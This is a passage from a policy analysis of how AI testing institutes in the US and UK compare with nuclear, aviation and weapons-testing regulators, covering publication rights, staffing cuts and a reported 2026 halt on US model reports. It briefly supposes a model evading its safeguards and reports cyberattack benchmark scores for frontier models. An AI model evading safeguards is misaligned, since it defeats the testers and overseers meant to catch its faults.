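Regulators' decisions are better evidence than accidents because there are many more of them and they come sooner. Researchers can check whether a regulator released damaging test results, overruled its specialists or refused an important company. By these measures, the AEC and NISA look bad, and Japan's new authority looks better than NISA. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a promotional mandate distorts decisions. Evidence that moving a regulator to a new parent body corrects the distortion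 comes mainly from Japan, where the government also changed the appointment and staffing rules at the same time.

The nuclear and offshore oil regulators all had powers that most AI institutes lack. They could license an activity or stop it, so a strict decision immediately cost a company money. An AI institute that tests models with developers' agreement cannot block a release, so its parent department has less reason to fear any single finding, and the pressure on the institute is probably weaker. However, a report that frightens customers or foreign governments could still cost a company money.

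Licensing also let outsiders challenge the AEC. Before it licensed a plant, the agency had to hold public hearings where critics could raise the cooling problem, and the national hearings that followed made its specialists' dissent public. Voluntary AI evaluations don't involve such hearings. If an institute's staff find that a model's safeguards fail and senior officials keep the result private, no licence application will force those officials to defend their decision in public.

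The AEC's treatment of its cooling tests is the part of these cases most relevant to AI institutes, because it did not depend on the power to license. The AEC moved money away from safety research, and when it still got a worrying result, it tried to keep that result quiet while seeking support for a technology it favoured. A department that controls an institute's budget and publications could do the same.

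## Aviation and weapons testing: technical bodies inside and outside the department they judge

Two other American bodies resemble the AI institutes more closely than the nuclear and offshore regulators do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes nonbinding recommendations. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office can report that a weapon does not work but cannot cancel it. The NTSB left its parent department in 1975, while the testing office is still inside the department that buys the weapons.

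Congress instead left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, in the Transportation Department and edited the part of its mandate about promoting aviation.

### Two words added to the FAA's mandate

The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to promote civil aviation as well as make flying safe, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. FAA staff had suggested three months earlier that the airline might need recertifying, yet after the crash the Transportation Secretary assured the public that the airline was safe. Critics blamed the dual mandate, and Congress amended it that October in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*.

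Congress made a small change to the section on the FAA's promotional duties, inserting the words "safety of" before "air commerce". The notes to the U.S. Code's *Air Commerce and Safety* record this change for the section's heading. The FAA now had to encourage the safety of air commerce instead of air commerce itself, but it kept its duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did.

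The 1996 change in wording was barely meant as a reform, so it is a little unfair to call it a failed one. But it is a good test of what new wording can do alone, because so little else changed.

### Boeing's employees as the FAA's representatives

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. This involves thousands of engineering judgements, many about systems that the manufacturer's engineers understand better than anyone in government, so the FAA delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing calls these employees authorised representatives. One of them might review a colleague's analysis of a flight-control failure and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies. If it does not, Boeing has to pay for the redesign.

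The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing had fitted the 737 with larger engines that affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

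The most detailed account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture.

Several of the committee's findings concern information that did not reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system,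 because calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

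Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives suggests why they kept quiet. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much to industry.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee accepted that the representatives broke no rule by staying silent in some cases, such as the 10-second test, which Boeing did not have to disclose. But it saw the fact that a compliant aircraft had crashed twice as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

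Not all of this amounts to capture. An independent FAA could have missed the same problems if it had relied on the same people for information, and the FAA's own offices also communicated badly with one another. The better evidence of capture is that FAA managers sometimes had the information and chose to disregard it, overruling their technical experts and siding with Boeing, as they did in a dispute over lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

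In December 2020, Congress changed delegation itself by requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose as representatives. It did not end delegation, because the FAA would need far more engineers to do all the work on its own. The 1996 amendment had changed the wording of the law but had not given the agency new engineers or its own source of test results, so the agency still depended on Boeing.

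### The accident investigators who left the department

The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department, alongside the FAA. It made its own findings but depended on the department for money and administrative support. Its job included deciding whether the department's own regulators had contributed to an accident.

In June 1972 a cargo door came open on a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and the floor. The FAA's head accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of issuing a compulsory order. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same kind of door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people.

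Congress made the NTSB a separate agency in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect the following April. Congress wrote in the Act that the board would have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from them. Critics make the same argument against today's AI institutes.

The DC-10 case supports only part of that reasoning. The board was still in the department when it reached the right answer and published it, but the FAA did not act on it. Leaving the department did not give the board any power to compel the FAA. A different provision of the 1974 Act is more useful here, because it requires the Transportation Secretary to answer each recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary can still refuse a recommendation, but must give reasons in a written reply that the public can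 read.

The board usually issues a preliminary report within about a month of a major accident, giving facts but no cause. It later opens a public file of evidence, which can include interviews, flight data and laboratory results. The board's members then debate the draft final report in public and vote on the probable cause. An official who wanted to soften the conclusion would have to contradict published evidence.

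The NTSB reports that recipients have acted satisfactorily on roughly four in five of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but the figure probably overstates its influence. The board itself decides what counts as satisfactory, and it may avoid recommendations that seem hopeless. The rate also doesn't account for delay. Around 1970, the board began calling for automatic systems to stop trains before they collide, and American railways finished installing them in 2020.

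The board depends on industry too. It has only about 400 staff, so it invites manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts of an accident. Companies cannot take part in the analysis, and the board can punish those that break its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation of a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, after a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters. The board could do this without losing access to evidence because it has a legal right to wreckage and records and can issue subpoenas. An AI institute in a dispute with a developer could lose access to the model it was testing.

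In return, nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so manufacturers have less reason to fight every finding. AI developers might accept franker public reports on similar terms, but someone harmed by a model would then be unable to use the best available account of its faults in court.

The NTSB's independence from the Department of Transportation does not protect it from the White House. Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the Supreme Court's later ruling on removal protection makes such dismissals harder to challenge.

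### A tester inside the Pentagon

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had jammed in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which performed badly in trials. The office checks whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The armed services, which want the weapons, run most of the tests under the office's oversight.

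The Pentagon's operational testing office has much stronger legal protections, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, than those in the House bill for the US centre. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for dismissing one. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. The director can see any relevant record in the department and send observers to any operational test.

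The reporting rules are even stricter. Each year the director must send a report to Congress and the Defense Secretary at the same time, so the Secretary cannot edit it first. The armed services may comment, but the director can issue the report without waiting for their comments. If the report contains restricted material, Congress must also get a version that can be distributed freely.

The office cannot legally shut down a weapons programme, whatever its tests find, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. But the Pentagon must wait for the office's report before it puts a major weapon into full production, even though the findings do not bind it. This requirement gives the office more influence than an AI institute has over a model's release.

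### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. A defender of the decision told CNN it was about "rooting out redundancies". Officials replied that no other body independently checks weapons across all the services.

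The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The order also stopped work by an outside contractor that held the office's test data, so staff lost access to the data for about two months.

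The size of the staffing cut depends on how posts are counted. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), based on GAO's audit, is the source of the usual figure, a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. GAO's unit-by-unit lists add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The testing office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. On the unit-by-unit figures, the workload rose from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly six, then fell to about four as posts were added.

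Some of GAO's evidence comes from interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in getting more colleagues. The shorter oversight list is stronger evidence, though staff cuts were not the only reason for it. For example, the office stopped checking the Army's new XM7 rifle in operational tests, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, even though the office was created partly because of the M16 rifle. It would still review the XM7's live-fire tests.

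Staff also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. According to Warren's letter, only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route were on the office's list in February 2026.

Congress tried to repair the damage in December 2025. According to amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Defense Secretary must now request enough money for the director's work. Congress also protected seven testing programmes from cuts until the end of September 2027, unless the Secretary sends it a plan and waits 30 days. But people can easily disagree about how much money is enough, and the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*.

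### The reports that left the website

On 30 July 2026 the testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. It moved the reports to a secure network that requires a military identity card. Babel, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that the office's own director, Amy Henninger, gave the order.

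The department's worry is reasonable in principle. Software that reads thousands of pages can find patterns that no single page reveals, and a list of weapons' unresolved faults would interest an enemy. But it is a weak reason to withdraw old reports, because a foreign intelligence service has had up to 25 years to save copies. The department also handled the withdrawal badly. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the department's site on 17 August. The group has since posted its own copies.

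Critics also think the removal was illegal. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August that Congress had always intended an unclassified public report, and asked him to restore the collection. The law on the testing office requires an unrestricted version for Congress, which is not quite the same as requiring publication online. The watchdog group points to another law that requires the department to make its reports to Congress available to the public. Its reading seems persuasive to me, although the group says only that the removal "appears to violate" federal law.

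Some critics suspect a political motive. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times that it was "suspicious" to gut the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. He said the Golden Dome missile defence system, for example, needs more scrutiny. The timing fits his suspicion, but nobody has produced evidence that officials cut the office to protect a particular weapon.

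The office's reports had disappeared from the web before. After the attacks of September 2001, the department kept one off its public site, though people could still get a printed copy. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, later described the reasoning to the Center for Public Integrity as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back online. During the Biden administration, officials planned to label the reports as controlled information, but dropped the plan after a public backlash. In December 2022 Congress tightened the law to require a version free of such controls, but this did not prevent the removal in 2026.

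Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost most of their force under pressure from officials and contractors. He said readers could once use them to tell good weapons from bad ones. If he is right, restoring the links would return only part of what the public has lost. The next annual report is due by 31 January 2027, and the department has not made clear whether the public will be able to read it.

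### Which protections would help an AI institute

The table shows who holds each of the five controls in the three bodies.

| Control | FAA | NTSB | Pentagon testing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Law requires it to certify new designs; the FAA decides which checks to delegate | Law requires it to investigate aviation accidents; the board decides how deeply | Director, who must cover major weapons and can add others |
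| Methods | FAA sets the rules; manufacturers' employees do many of the checks | Board, with companies helping to establish facts | Services run the tests; the office reviews them and can send observers |
| Publication | FAA, but much of the evidence is company information | Board, with public files and meetings | Director reports to Congress; public access has proved fragile |
| Appointments and staff | President and Senate choose its head | President and Senate choose five members, at most three from one party | President and Senate choose the director; the Defense Secretary cut the staff |
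| Money | Congress, through the Transportation Department | Congress, which sees the board's own budget request | Congress, through the Defense Department |

The wording of the mandate seems to matter least. Removing the US centre's duty to resist foreign regulation would still be worthwhile, but the FAA's experience suggests that the centre would remain just as dependent on companies.

An AI institute has one advantage over the FAA, because its staff can test the model themselves. But they may not know what the developer's own tests found. If a company sees a model evade its safeguards in March and gives the institute a slightly different version in May, the institute could test that version well and still miss the problem, much as the FAA missed the 10-second result. Requiring developers to hand over adverse internal results would help more than adding another sentence about safety to the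 institute's mandate.

A body's place in government matters mainly because it affects who controls the body's money and staff. Hegseth could shrink the Pentagon's testing office without changing its reports, while a Transportation Secretary has no such power over the NTSB. But being outside the department is not enough when someone else controls the evidence. In July 2026, the Pentagon blocked GAO, which belongs to Congress, from releasing a report on the F-35 fighter by declaring that the report contained controlled information. An AI institute that left its department could meet the same obstacle if companies could declare its test results confidential.

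The right to publish is the most valuable of these protections, but it needs support from the others. The Pentagon's testing office has an excellent publication rule, but the Secretary could still leave it with too few people to produce good findings, and its own director could put the reports behind a login. An AI institute's founding law could guard against both problems by setting a minimum number of technical staff, where the House bill sets a maximum, and by requiring the institute to deposit a copy of every public report with a library or legislature that the department does not run.

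The NTSB's publication system would need some changes to work for an AI institute. A plane crash is public before the investigators arrive, so nobody can keep it off the board's agenda. An AI institute looks for dangers before they cause harm, and outsiders may never learn which tests it skipped. It would have to publish a list of the models it tested, including those on which it released no findings.

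Replies to recommendations would also have to come faster. Ninety days is tolerable for a change to a cargo door, but a company may release an AI model a week or two after the institute tests it. The rule could instead require a developer to state, before release, whether it had fixed the problem and, if not, why it was going ahead. The company could then no longer ignore a warning without leaving a record, though the institute would not have a veto.

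## Who decides what is published: the US centre in 2025 and 2026

The US centre has no legal right to publish what it finds. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the AI models it reviewed. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the instruction. The centre released a 21-page report on a Chinese model less than six weeks after the story appeared, so some later accounts are wrong to describe it as silent since then.

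### What the centre published before June 2026

In late 2024, the centre published results from pre-release tests it ran with the UK institute on one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. After Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, its reports on particular models were about Chinese ones, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. NIST's list of the centre's news includes no report devoted to an American model since the renaming. The list has gaps, but a government evaluation of a leading American model would have been hard to miss.

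The centre was certainly testing American models, but it was already keeping most of its 40 or more evaluations private long before the reported halt. Its agreements with companies did not require it to publish them. The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

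A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas. The first was the "diffusion and adoption of AI" in the American economy, and later ones included the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. The closest to testing American models for dangers was support for their "secure deployment".

In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST's news list still omits the agreements. The press had already covered them, so the removal cannot have kept them secret.

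### What the June executive order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. By the same deadline, they also had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

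The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order requires the director to consult several officials on this, but the Commerce Secretary is not one of them. The Commerce Department does have a consulting role in the wider work, through the head of NIST. The order never mentions the centre, although the centre was already testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

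Nothing in the order forbids the centre to publish. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, not the centre's work on biological and chemical weapons. The order provides for nondisclosure terms, but these concern models that companies share under the framework and would not cover a Chinese model that anyone can download. If officials told the centre to stop publishing model reports altogether, they went well beyond the order's text.

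They could still have had a sensible reason. Suppose the NSA secretly decides that a model counts as "covered" if it completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If the centre then publishes several American models' scores on similar tasks, and outsiders can see which models the government treats differently, a foreign intelligence service could estimate the threshold. That risk would justify a pause while officials wrote rules about which results the centre could release, but not a permanent ban.

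### The reported instruction

The Journal did report that officials directed the centre to hold back its public reports while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would go on testing models and working with other agencies.

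Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". She did not confirm or deny the instruction.

The Journal's story is fairly credible because it cited "multiple people familiar with the matter" (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). But both members of Congress who later wrote to the government about the halt cited the Journal, so their letters do not independently confirm it.

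### What stopped and what did not

The centre's reports on particular models since the 2025 renaming show that the halt was not complete.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek |
| *9 June 2026* | *The Journal reports the halt* | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
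| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with the UK institute | Moonshot AI |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |

The centre has continued to publish some research, although an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November said that it "has stopped publishing its research". Besides the three reports on Chinese models, it has published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems, and later in November it released its draft guidance on uplift. The story's narrower claim, that the centre stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, does not fit the GLM-5.2 report, which has a section on the model's safeguards.

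The centre even published figures for leading American models. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with three of them on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57.2 per cent of the possible milestones, compared with 40.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The centre ran this test with some of the American models' safeguards switched off.

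Fear of Mythos had reportedly helped to cause the halt, yet the government published a figure for Mythos's skill at building cyberattacks in a report on a Chinese model. The figure looks like proof of an American lead in that report, but it would look like a warning in a report on Mythos.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released six days later, disclosed less about the strongest competitors. Its text does not name them, referring only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". This could reflect a new rule, the British partner's preference or the haste of a preliminary report.

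The evidence best fits a pause that either exempted Chinese models or ended for them by mid-July, before the framework was due on 1 August. The pause's effect on reports about American models is harder to judge, because the renamed centre had not been publishing any. Officials may have blocked reports that were nearly ready, or formally banned a kind of report the centre had already stopped publishing.

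Findings about American models can also reach the public through system cards, which companies publish to describe a new model and its tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by the US centre. The centre may have found some and told the companies privately.

### Letters from a Republican and a Democrat

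Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt on 26 June. He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and only copied Lutnick, so he seems to have thought that the White House, rather than the Commerce Department, controlled the centre's publications.

In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help American developers and independent testers, and that public reports on DeepSeek's weaknesses help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with the centre.

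Budd's argument shows that someone who wants American AI companies to succeed can also want the centre to publish. But the reports he cited were about a Chinese company. A damaging report on an American model would be a much harder test of his argument.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why the centre could not publish its model assessments and why the department had removed the details of its testing agreements. He also complained that, according to press reports, the centre's latest evaluations no longer included results on whether Chinese models censored their answers or repeated the party's talking points. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the centre to study this and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

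The GLM-5.2 report supports Khanna's complaint. It covers the model's general abilities, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber skills, although it is labelled preliminary.

This omission is puzzling because a department that wants American AI to beat Chinese AI has good reason to publicise Chinese censorship, and such results would not help anyone build a weapon. A small staff may have had more urgent work. The words "as appropriate" also let the department argue that it has followed the plan. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

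### The framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued federal agencies over the framework, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

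The administration reached an agreement with the group that month. But it later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, sent the group the refusal in a letter. This is firmer evidence than the Journal's story about the halt, because the refusal was in writing and the group showed it to reporters.

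Security is a weaker reason to keep the framework secret than to keep test results secret. An attacker can use a test result to find a model's vulnerabilities, but the framework should mostly set out who tests the models, when, and what the companies have agreed to. The government could black out the technical threshold and publish the rest. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is allowed to publish results from tests under the framework, or whether a company can veto publication.

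In September Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied.

### The change to the scientific integrity policy

On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, which governs how officials treat government scientists' work. The January 2025 version protected data against suppression, delay and alteration. According to a letter of complaint to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the revision removed those protections. The revision also removed a provision for independent reviews of facilities and methods.

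A coalition of statistical and social science organisations pointed out in COPAFS's *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions to the Department of Commerce Scientific Integrity* (2026) that the policy had also dropped its ban on political interference or inappropriate influence in the collection, analysis and release of data. The policy no longer explicitly protected whistleblowers who report breaches of scientific integrity.

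The policy applies to the department and its agencies, so it covers NIST and the centre. In a letter, the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) names NIST among the bodies whose unbiased data the public relies on. If a political appointee now delays an evaluation because its conclusion is embarrassing, the centre's scientists can no longer cite a departmental rule that plainly forbids the delay. General federal whistleblower law still applies, but it would not by itself get the evaluation released.

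None of the three letters quotes an explanation from the department. Wyden asked what internal review had led to the change and requested an answer by 9 November. The closest thing to a rationale is Lutnick's August 2025 remark about economic data, not AI, cited in the Banking Committee letter, that the independence of federal statistical agencies was "nonsense".

The revision was probably not about AI. It came one day after the Census Bureau, another part of the department, published a heavily criticised report on noncitizens voting in the 2020 election. All three letters are mainly about official statistics.

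The revision also cannot explain the June halt, because the old protections against suppression and delay were still in force when White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. Those protections evidently did not prevent the halt. A departmental policy is a weak defence against the White House, but it might have been more useful against pressure from within the department.

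### Reporting to the White House

According to the October report, three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters cited a senior Commerce Department official as saying that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around April. If that is right, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers when he reportedly told it to stop publishing in June.

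The Associated Press story in November differed slightly, citing two former officials, also anonymous, who said the White House arrangement was informal. Neither story cites a written order. Officially, the centre still belongs to NIST, whose director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head in July after Chris Fall resigned, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Informal supervision is harder for outsiders to check than a formal transfer, which would produce documents that Congress could demand. With an informal arrangement, someone at the White House can ask by telephone for changes to a draft, and the published report will still carry NIST's name.

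Some evidence supports the argument that the move could give the centre more influence. In the same week as the Journal's story, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take Mythos and Fable offline. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among senior officials and business leaders. Those officials might be more likely to listen to evaluators who worked directly for them.

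Critics worry about what the same officials could do with the findings. Suppose the centre finds similar flaws in two companies' models while the White House is in a public dispute with one of the companies. An official could release that company's result and withhold the other's. The public would then get a false picture, even though both tests were sound. A department responsible for economic growth would be tempted to protect the whole industry, and the White House might also be tempted to punish part of it.

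Nobody has produced evidence that officials have altered or selectively released a finding in this way. Both sides may be right, since the centre could gain influence inside government while outsiders trust it less. It could limit that loss of trust by briefing the White House immediately but publishing on a fixed schedule that the White House cannot change.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. It said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.

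### Industry promotion, security and political control

The aim of promoting industry best explains the centre's choice of subjects. Lutnick's 2025 mandate and the focus areas from March 2026 both emphasise competition with China, and the published reports follow that emphasis. But promotion may not fully explain the choice, because the companies' agreements with the centre did not provide for public reports on their models.

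The department's role in promoting industry explains the June halt much less well. Lutnick, who runs the department, restricted a leading American company's best models in the week the story appeared. The industry was also not united in wanting a quieter centre, since OpenAI had called for a stronger one the week before. Individual companies did have influence, but one company complaining about another is different from a department protecting its industry. Amazon, for example, took concerns about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

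Security policy is the best reason for temporarily withholding results about American models' cyber skills. The order had just made similar testing classified, and the government needed to decide what it could safely release. This reason does not apply to the hidden framework, the deleted web page or the missing censorship results. Officials also applied it unevenly. The GLM-5.2 report revealed that a model anyone can download never refused to help build cyberattacks in a set of ten tasks. An attacker could use that information immediately, whereas an American company could fix a weakness in its own model before the centre described it.

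Central political control fits more of the events than promotion or security does. White House officials reportedly ordered the halt and helped to run the centre, and Cairncross's office refused to release the framework documents. But these events show who made the decisions more clearly than why. Officials may have taken control for security reasons, to help particular companies or to win an argument with colleagues. Axios reported that Cairncross and Bessent were clashing over how far the Treasury should be involved in AI policy. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blamed contradictory impulses within the administration as well as outside interests. Some of the decisions that look planned may well have resulted from confusion.

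On the present evidence, moving the centre out of the Commerce Department would have done little to prevent the halt, because White House officials can pressure any agency in the executive branch. A security agency would probably have published less to begin with. A move would be the obvious remedy if the department had silenced the centre to protect AI companies. The department did make interference easier, though, if Lutnick did invite the two White House officials to help run the centre. A statutory duty to publish summaries would have given the centre's director grounds to refuse the instruction in any department.

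## The British institute and others inside ministries for growth

The UK institute is the best available test of whether an evaluator can do serious work inside a ministry for growth. Until the summer of 2026 it was part of a department that promoted the British AI industry. It has more money than the US centre, and it reports on American models by name.

On 22 July 2026 Burnham broke up that department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. In December the institute's website still named the old department as its parent, so the transfer may be unfinished or the page out of date. The institute's work before the announcement is therefore the clearest evidence of how it operated inside a growth ministry.

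### What else the department did

The department's growth programme was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. It proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where companies can more easily get planning permission and electricity for data centres. The government also set up the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British AI companies.

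The department made agreements with companies whose models the AI Security Institute tests. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day Kyle renamed the institute, and another with OpenAI that July. It hoped to use their models in public services and, in OpenAI's case, to attract investment in data centres. The institute has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind.

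The Sovereign AI Fund probably creates less of a conflict than these partnerships do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. The fund loses nothing from a damaging report on one of their models, and the report might even help a British competitor. The US Commerce Department is in a harder position, because it promotes the same companies that its centre tests. British ministers are tempted instead to avoid annoying an American company that might build a data centre in Britain.

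Jade Leung worked on both promotion and testing until the end of September 2026, as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. When she stepped back, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the two-task model, her two jobs competed for her time. Her dual role also gave the testers a colleague whom the Prime Minister listened to, and outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger.

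Ministers have described the institute itself as part of the growth programme. In March, Narayan (2026) gave a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, to a parliamentary question about whether the government's models of AI risk were good enough. He said that the institute worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

### The move to the Prime Minister's office

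The new arrangement keeps testing and promotion together. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) put the institute in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce. The Taskforce's job is to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity". Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientist, chairs both the Taskforce and a project to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge. Narayan leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet.

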